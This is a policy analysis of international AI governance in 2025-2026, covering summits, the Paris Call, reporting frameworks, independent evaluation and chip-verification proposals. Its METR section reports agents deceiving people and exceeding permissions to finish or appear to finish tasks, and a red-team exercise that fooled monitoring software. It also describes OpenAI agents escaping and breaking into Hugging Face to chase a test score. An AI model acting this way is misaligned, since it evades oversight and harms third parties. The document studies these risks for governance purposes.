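Smaller groups of governments have been meeting developers for longer. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the agenda had shifted towards investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

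France then invited AI developers to a summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China. The invitees to the summit, held at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, were executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, along with several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. The executives joined the leaders at a working lunch about regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries.

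The G7 can issue joint declarations, which have political weight but no legal force. The leaders adopted nine at Évian. The declaration on children dealt most directly with AI companies. It called for AI systems suited to the user's age and for coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Other discussions at the summit touched on incident sharing and supply chains. But the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which is part of its Hiroshima AI Process and which ministers had updated only a month earlier. The executives had unusually close access to the people who could regulate them, but only as guests at a lunch, and the G7 gave them no further role.

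### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and asked for signatures to a text that the French presidency published that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Of these meetings, this one came closest to a joint commitment, because developers signed the same text as governments.

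The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Several of the companies that signed, such as the video company Synthesia, are not frontier developers.

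The text has three main parts. In the first, on evaluation, signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make developers' results easier to compare. But the text does not specify who will write the framework, who will run the repository or when either should be in place. It also does not define "non-sensitive", which leaves much room for keeping results private.

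The part on responsibility contains the developers' most specific promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, when the public would not otherwise know that a model existed. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". These conditions allow companies that already admit evaluators to continue as before, and the rest to argue that testing would be inappropriate.

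The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so what they must do depends on the country. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, a presidential order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory federal licensing of new models. Stricter American law could make the commitment more demanding.

Much of the remaining language is softer. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping safeguards from a model, but want to preserve the benefits of open weights. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring for new capabilities and of protecting their researchers who raise concerns. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

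In the part on warnings, the signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems, but agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

The Call sets no deadlines, no shared limits on risk, no penalties and no date for a second meeting. Without shared limits, each developer still decides alone when a model has become dangerous enough to switch off, which weakens even the promise to build shutdown mechanisms. In Seoul, companies had at least agreed to set their own limits.

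CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call has no means of enforcement. In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, whose title refers to the seven themes, or "chakras", of the Indian summit, it argued for an IAEA for AI that would set common red lines and check that countries respected them. CeSIA expects voluntary principles to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. Its criticism of the Call's text is fair, since a signatory could do very little without clearly breaking its word. It is less clear that Macron could have got more, because an inspection agency without the United States and China would have few frontier developers to inspect, and neither country was willing to sign even the Call.

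### The American and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify a "new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology".

The United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue only at working level, and a senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States puts more effort into arrangements that it leads itself. One is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement from that summit in favour of AI-led growth. At home, President Trump met AI executives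 in September, and they signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

China presents itself as the defender of the UN. China's representative in Vienna, Li Song, says in China Daily's *Envoy* (2026) that China firmly supports the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. When the Dialogue and the Panel were launched, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution behind them "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" over technology. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models instead.

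China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in that city. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that all countries are welcome to join and describes the aim as "an international platform for enhancing mutual trust, building consensus, and deepening cooperation". The stated aim does not include testing or limiting models, and the ministry invites countries to join but states no role for developers.

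Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. WAICO is only months old and may still take on more definite tasks, but for now it offers the United States no obvious reason to join.

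The US government objects to global institutions with authority over AI, while China supports them in principle but has said less about what they should require of Chinese companies. A weak universal body would suit China reasonably well and place few demands on it, so it is hard to tell how far China would still support a global body if inspections were proposed.

### Universal membership and small groups

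| Forum | Who takes part | Role of developers | What it can decide | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states, companies, academics, civil society | Participants and speakers | Nothing binding | Both, the US at working level |
| UN Security Council | 15 states and invited speakers | Speakers, by invitation | Binding resolutions | Both, each with a veto |
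| G7 at Évian | G7 leaders, five partner countries, invited executives | Guests at a lunch | Joint declarations | US only |
| Paris Call | Six or nine countries, nine or ten companies | Signatories | Voluntary promises | Neither signed |
| WAICO | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | None stated | No stated powers over AI models | China only |

One argument for universal membership is fairness. An accident with a frontier model could harm people in any country, most of whom have no say over the companies in California or Beijing. Wide membership would also make limits harder to evade, because developers would have fewer countries without limits to move their data centres to.

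Small groups are faster. Macron got signatures from governments and companies at a single meeting, while the Dialogue needed almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to its first session, which was not meant to settle anything. But the small group was fast partly because it left out those who would have objected. According to the Panel, the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A group that includes neither country can write a good text quickly and still have little influence over frontier AI development.

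In the forums that do include both governments, either can block a decision, formally in the Security Council and in practice at the Dialogue. The G20, a group of large economies, also includes both and might be a useful middle size. Miliband said that Britain would make control of AI central to discussions when it leads the group in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would resist.

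For the moment, direct talks between the United States and China may be the most promising route. In July, participants in the anonymous discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. By October, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the two countries had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the UN's universal processes. A wider forum could later extend such a deal to other countries. One speaker in July thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new ones.

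### What a standing forum for developers would need

A forum can help rivals coordinate only if it meets often enough for them to notice when one of them changes its behaviour. None of these forums gives frontier developers a regular meeting about the risks of their models. The G7 lunch at Évian and the Security Council meeting both happened because France held the presidency. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and may not want to repeat the lunch.

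Developers would also have to be members, with an obligation to send people who can speak for the company. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July, is a model for this. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its priority, however, is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A commission on frontier risk could copy the format but choose its companies by the capability of their models, which would bring in Moonshot and perhaps DeepSeek. It would need engineers and safety researchers at most of its meetings, since chief executives are unlikely to settle how to test a model on their own.

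The Dialogue already has a joint secretariat, whose work includes handling registration for a very large conference. A secretariat for developers would need technical staff to draft common tests between meetings, track what each company had promised and follow up when one failed to deliver. It would also need lawyers, because competition law limits what rivals may agree even when a public body hosts them.

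A secure channel is the hardest thing to supply. Speeches at the Security Council are public, so no developer would use one to describe an unfixed weakness in its model. Altman asked there for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, but a channel between American and Chinese developers would be more delicate, because each side would worry that the other might exploit a warning before anyone could fix the problem. Participants in the July discussion suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. A host could likewise receive a developer's full report and pass on to its rivals only what they need to protect their systems.

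Such a forum could leave every decision about limits to governments. That might make it easier for the United States to accept, since it sent Bessent to the Paris talks but would not sign the result.

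## Reporting, outside testing and incident alerts

A developer can tell outsiders selected facts about its work and keep the research itself private. It might answer a questionnaire, let others test its models or report an accident. A company gives up much less this way than by opening its laboratory, and several frontier developers already do some of it.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which organisations explain how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studies the first round of reports.

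The framework has 39 open-ended questions in seven sections. They cover how an organisation identifies and tests for risks, how it secures its systems, what it publishes about their capabilities and limits, and who deals with incidents. They also cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Answers can be any length. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes every report it receives.

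By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, nine of them from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China. Participation is open only to organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a business chamber's copy of the OECD's announcement, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NTT and Fujitsu among the respondents.

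The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks* and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This finding is based on what the organisations wrote about themselves. In parallel, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants, who had varied reasons for reporting and objected to the researchers' idea of scoring or ranking the reports.

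Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. Companies found the exercise useful internally, but outsiders would struggle to compare the results. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and several organisations marked questions as "not applicable". Thirteen reports described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Bogen and colleagues want more certainty about who the reports are for and stronger checks on what they contain.

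The OECD has since issued a second version. According to its page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the new version is open to a wider range of organisations that develop, deploy or provide advanced AI, and reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that the streamlined process would help small and medium-sized companies in particular. That should bring in more reports, but it does little to help readers compare Anthropic with OpenAI. The questions are mostly about a company's general practices, so even a full and honest answer may not reveal what its newest model can do.

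### Joint tests by government institutes

Testers can find out some of this for themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that evaluate AI models. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, AISI, 2026). Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had just been renamed when members met in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

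The Network ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one of these exercises, in which Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. The institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how capable they were at cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

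These exercises are meant to improve the tests, not to pass or fail developers. They still help build the common test that developers lack, because institutes in Singapore and London now have some practice at getting comparable results. But AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the third exercise, and China is not in the Network. The American institute, CAISI, did host the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), says CAISI will keep using the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

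Good testing also depends on which models are tested. A developer usually uses its best model before anyone else does, and may run it with fewer safeguards than the public version. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. An institute that tests only released models could then be testing old ones.

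### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, such as how they used those models themselves. METR is funded by donations, though the companies it assesses have also given it free access to their models for its research.

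METR first assessed what AI agents inside the companies could do, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The evaluators used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

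METR then looked at whether agents would attempt anything harmful. It drew on public reports, incidents that companies had described to it privately, and cases of agents cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

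A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, to test whether safeguards would stop one. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitoring did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Companies can usually read a model's reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

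METR concluded overall that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July fits that warning fairly well, although those agents wanted a better test score, not lasting independence.

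### How an answer reaches the reader

For the report, METR asked the companies whether their models had architectures that allow them to do their hard thinking in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. This was especially important for monitoring, because watching a model's written reasoning is not much of a safeguard if the model can think this way.

The employee who ran the project describes the procedure on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to plan its report's argument in advance, because every question had to relate obviously to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It sent the questionnaire to a contact at each company. The contacts passed the answers up the hierarchy, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received a formal reply. Each company could then redact anything it had supplied. For months, only a very small group at METR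 could see and discuss all the material.

Readers received only a statement that none of the four companies used such architectures, and they have no way to examine the designs. METR did not have to rely entirely on the companies' word, because it also measured how models performed on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing.

The neuralese question worked because METR already knew what to worry about. METR could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the organiser compared the method to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

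Secrecy also made the evaluators' thinking worse. Once METR could talk to a wider range of experts, those experts raised many considerations that the small group had missed. The researcher inside Anthropic could not tell a manager how the exercise was going. METR has six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). It warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, since that also reveals information. Such rules probably make companies more willing to share, but they leave fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake.

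### What changes between the private and public versions

A company's wording can also leave out information without a redaction. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

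METR's access has improved since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact METR's work or veto its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms and report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to redact.

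The better access came with heavy redaction. Under the new terms, METR may tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depends on it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for more people to examine it.

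METR and Anthropic also disagreed on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider trying to judge who is right has to rely mostly on which organisation they trust more.

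### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's assessment were meant to remove anything that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This last reason is more than commercial. Evidence about how AI speeds up research may well show how to speed it up, and an isolated project could read it in a public report. A company that wants the whole field to go more slowly therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold that evidence. But the same sentence would also cover a redaction made only to protect profits or avoid embarrassment, and readers cannot tell which kind of redaction they are seeing.

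In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is worth little without the evidence behind it. Publishing that evidence lets other scientists reach their own conclusions and makes it harder for a company to rely on a friendly evaluator. It also helps rival developers copy each other's safety work. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers learn about this work mainly from public sources, which usually contain too little detail to copy it.

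Cotra mentions that people have tried sharing evidence privately between laboratories and found it very difficult. An international body might do somewhat better, because it could hold the unredacted file and let evaluators from several countries read it and publish separate judgements. This would expose commercial secrets less than a public report would. It is unclear whether an American company would let Chinese evaluators read its file, or a Chinese company would let American evaluators read its own.

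### What counts as an incident

The attack on Hugging Face shows how long it can take for an accident to become known. The AI Incident Database dates the attack to 11 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, using more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, notes that the company took a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The agents had started using their unauthorised message board on 12 May.

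OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met part of this description, but it is far from clear that they met all of it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, also concludes that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds.

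The definition is backwards because a company would have to establish deception and catastrophic risk before filing the report that is supposed to help people establish them. Even then, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. On 26 August, OpenAI published 38 pages on the attack, with help from CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). It did so voluntarily, more than six weeks after the attack.

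Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report model theft and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, along with anything unexpected that changes our understanding of what AI can do. The requirement would also cover models used internally. To limit the burden, companies could send a brief notice first and the details later, and governments could accept some reports in anonymous or combined form.

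Europe sets stricter deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. EU law also allows the Commission to share what it learns with other countries under confidentiality agreements, whereas some US state laws restrict sharing companies' disclosures about their internal use of AI.

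A common format would make such exchanges easier. The OECD offers one with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. But there is no duty to warn other countries. The Paris Call only promises to explore a mechanism for reporting incidents, and the chief executives who asked the Security Council for faster alerts did not get them.

Such a duty has existed in nuclear safety for 40 years. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification. The country responsible for an accident must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety abroad. The first notice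 covers what happened, when and where, and further details follow.

For AI, the equivalent trigger could be an agent escaping its test environment and reaching someone else's computers. This is much easier to establish than deception, and a company could report it before anyone knew why it happened. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified on the first day, but OpenAI could not have reported it then because it did not yet know. An alert system therefore has to take reports from victims as well as developers, and have someone who can match their reports.

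### What an isolated project could keep hidden

These arrangements work best with a company that keeps its research private but lets evaluators in. METR, for example, learned how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating, what the internal models could do and how easily someone could fool the monitors. A government that received such findings every few months would have some warning that a company was getting ahead of the others, perhaps well before it released anything.

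The Frontier Risk Report included four companies, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them. Outsiders can also infer little from an evaluator's silence. METR, for example, asks its staff to avoid remarking informally that no laboratory is close to some capability, even if they know it to be true.

The questionnaires would also do little against a company that set out to deceive, because it could answer every question about the models it disclosed and leave out another one. Evaluators who work in the company's offices and on its networks are more likely to notice a hidden project, but only if the project is in those offices and on those networks.

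An accident might expose an undisclosed project. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public without knowing whose agents were responsible, and investigators could in principle trace an unknown project's agents in the same way. This would work only if the agents got out and someone noticed. A covert project that kept its models off the internet would leave no such sign, so other states would have to look for its chips, buildings and electricity supply instead.

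## Counting chips and inspecting data centres to find undeclared projects

To find an undeclared project, an international body needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because developers cannot build frontier AI without it.

Very few companies make AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. *Domestic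 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between one and three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. An AI inspectorate would therefore have fewer factories to watch, though that advantage may shrink as China builds up its own chip industry.

Proposals usually count chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The proposals measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to produce the model.

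### Following a chip from the factory

The process starts with a register. In Belfield's version, every advanced chip has a unique identifier, each transfer is recorded in a chain of custody, and auditors make random checks. Scher and colleagues would post monitors at the plants that make memory and processors, and at the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly. A plant without monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh or X-ray the larger vehicles as they left.

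A factory register misses the chips that companies have already bought. Governments would have to trace these through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and intelligence gathering. Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and submit a list of locations, quantities and serial numbers. The country then updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

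Inspectors then compare the chips in each building with the register. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, so the body also needs to monitor their use. Scher and colleagues list several ways to do this, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to check it against its declaration. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections could be approved for running models only.

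Belfield describes a less intrusive check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This should matter to companies that already redact their reports to outside evaluators.

These remote checks are not yet secure enough to replace people. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that developing on-chip controls that could withstand a capable government will take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access, and chips whose use they could not verify would have to stay switched off. The IAEA already combines visits with technology at nuclear sites, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

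The last step is to investigate discrepancies. Suppose a factory's records show that it sent 10,000 chips to a company, but inspectors find only 9,600. The company may have resold or scrapped the other 400, so the body would first ask for the paperwork. The MIRI draft closes a gap in the records by counting broken chips as working until the body certifies that they have been destroyed.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the body can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A register can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Finding the site would probably take satellite images, other intelligence or a whistleblower. The draft voids any employment contract that forbids whistleblowing and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

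### Three designs for an inspectorate

The three most detailed designs have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China jointly supervise development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the plan; the blog's author wrote some of it and strongly supports it. Belfield wants an International AI Agency to check that countries regulate their developers properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement to give countries a reason to do so.

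| Design | Who inspects | What they see | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Chip registers and chip use; code and data for larger training runs | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions; sabotage or military force as a last resort |
| Plan A, as described by Astral Codex Ten | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | The location of nearly all chips and what they are doing | The other side finds out; no set penalty |
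| Belfield | National regulators and auditors, whom the international agency monitors | Companies' risk assessments, anonymised chip use, safety tests | Regulators halt the training run and may impose sanctions; a country without certified rules cannot import advanced chips |

The MIRI draft is the strictest. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train a near-frontier model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from two inspectors on site, one American and one Chinese, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of older models, since nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

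The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers get around any limit on computing power. It would ban or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

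This restriction conflicts with openness. Under the draft, countries may not publish, teach or share banned research, so scientists outside the monitored sites would see less of the field than they do now. Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and relies on chip controls to make publishing algorithms safe.

The MIRI draft's procedure for challenge inspections is also weak. These inspections require consensus on an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Even when both agree, the inspected country has 24 hours to grant access, the inspectors need its approval, and it need not accept more than 20 visits a year. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects and encouraging them to use their own intelligence services. But if a government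 had strong suspicions and could not get an inspection, it would have to either wait or escalate to sanctions or sabotage. Barring a country from vetoing inspections of itself would be safer, though both governments would probably resist it.

Plan A lets companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models, but only in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capability that the two governments raise together. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate at least 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace many of the rest through suppliers' customer records. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, which does not estimate the cost of the technology or of moving the chips.

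The 98.5% figure is a forecast, since nobody has tried such a search. The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 300,000 of them would be unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. But it says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. The team worries even more that the agreement might collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026.

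Belfield's proposal relies more on incentives than on policing. A company that rejected oversight could not build up a large stock of advanced chips, and a country whose rules the agency had not certified could not import them. The agency would grow gradually, starting with tests of frontier models and trying out inspections only in its fifth phase. Belfield accepts that building the institutions may take years or decades. National authorities would do much of the checking, so other countries would have to trust that the agency had looked closely before it issued a certificate.

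An import ban would hurt the United States and China, the countries that matter most, less than a country that has to buy all its chips abroad, because American companies design most of the chips and China is learning to make its own. Belfield's agreement would therefore do more to stop a third country from starting a covert project than to reassure the United States and China about each other.

### Does dangerous AI still need visible computing?

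All three designs assume that nobody can build a dangerous system without a large number of chips. Belfield states this assumption explicitly and acknowledges that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Two disclosures in late 2026 cast doubt on this assumption.

The first came from Anthropic on 4 December, alongside *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A commenter replying to backslashN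 (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* pointed out that the very largest models, such as Claude Fable, may well have used more.

The disclosure matters because 10²⁶ operations had become a standard trigger for regulation. An agency that examined only models above that level would have missed most of Anthropic's releases this year. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. It cannot be sure, since developers usually keep these figures secret, which also makes it hard for regulators to set a threshold.

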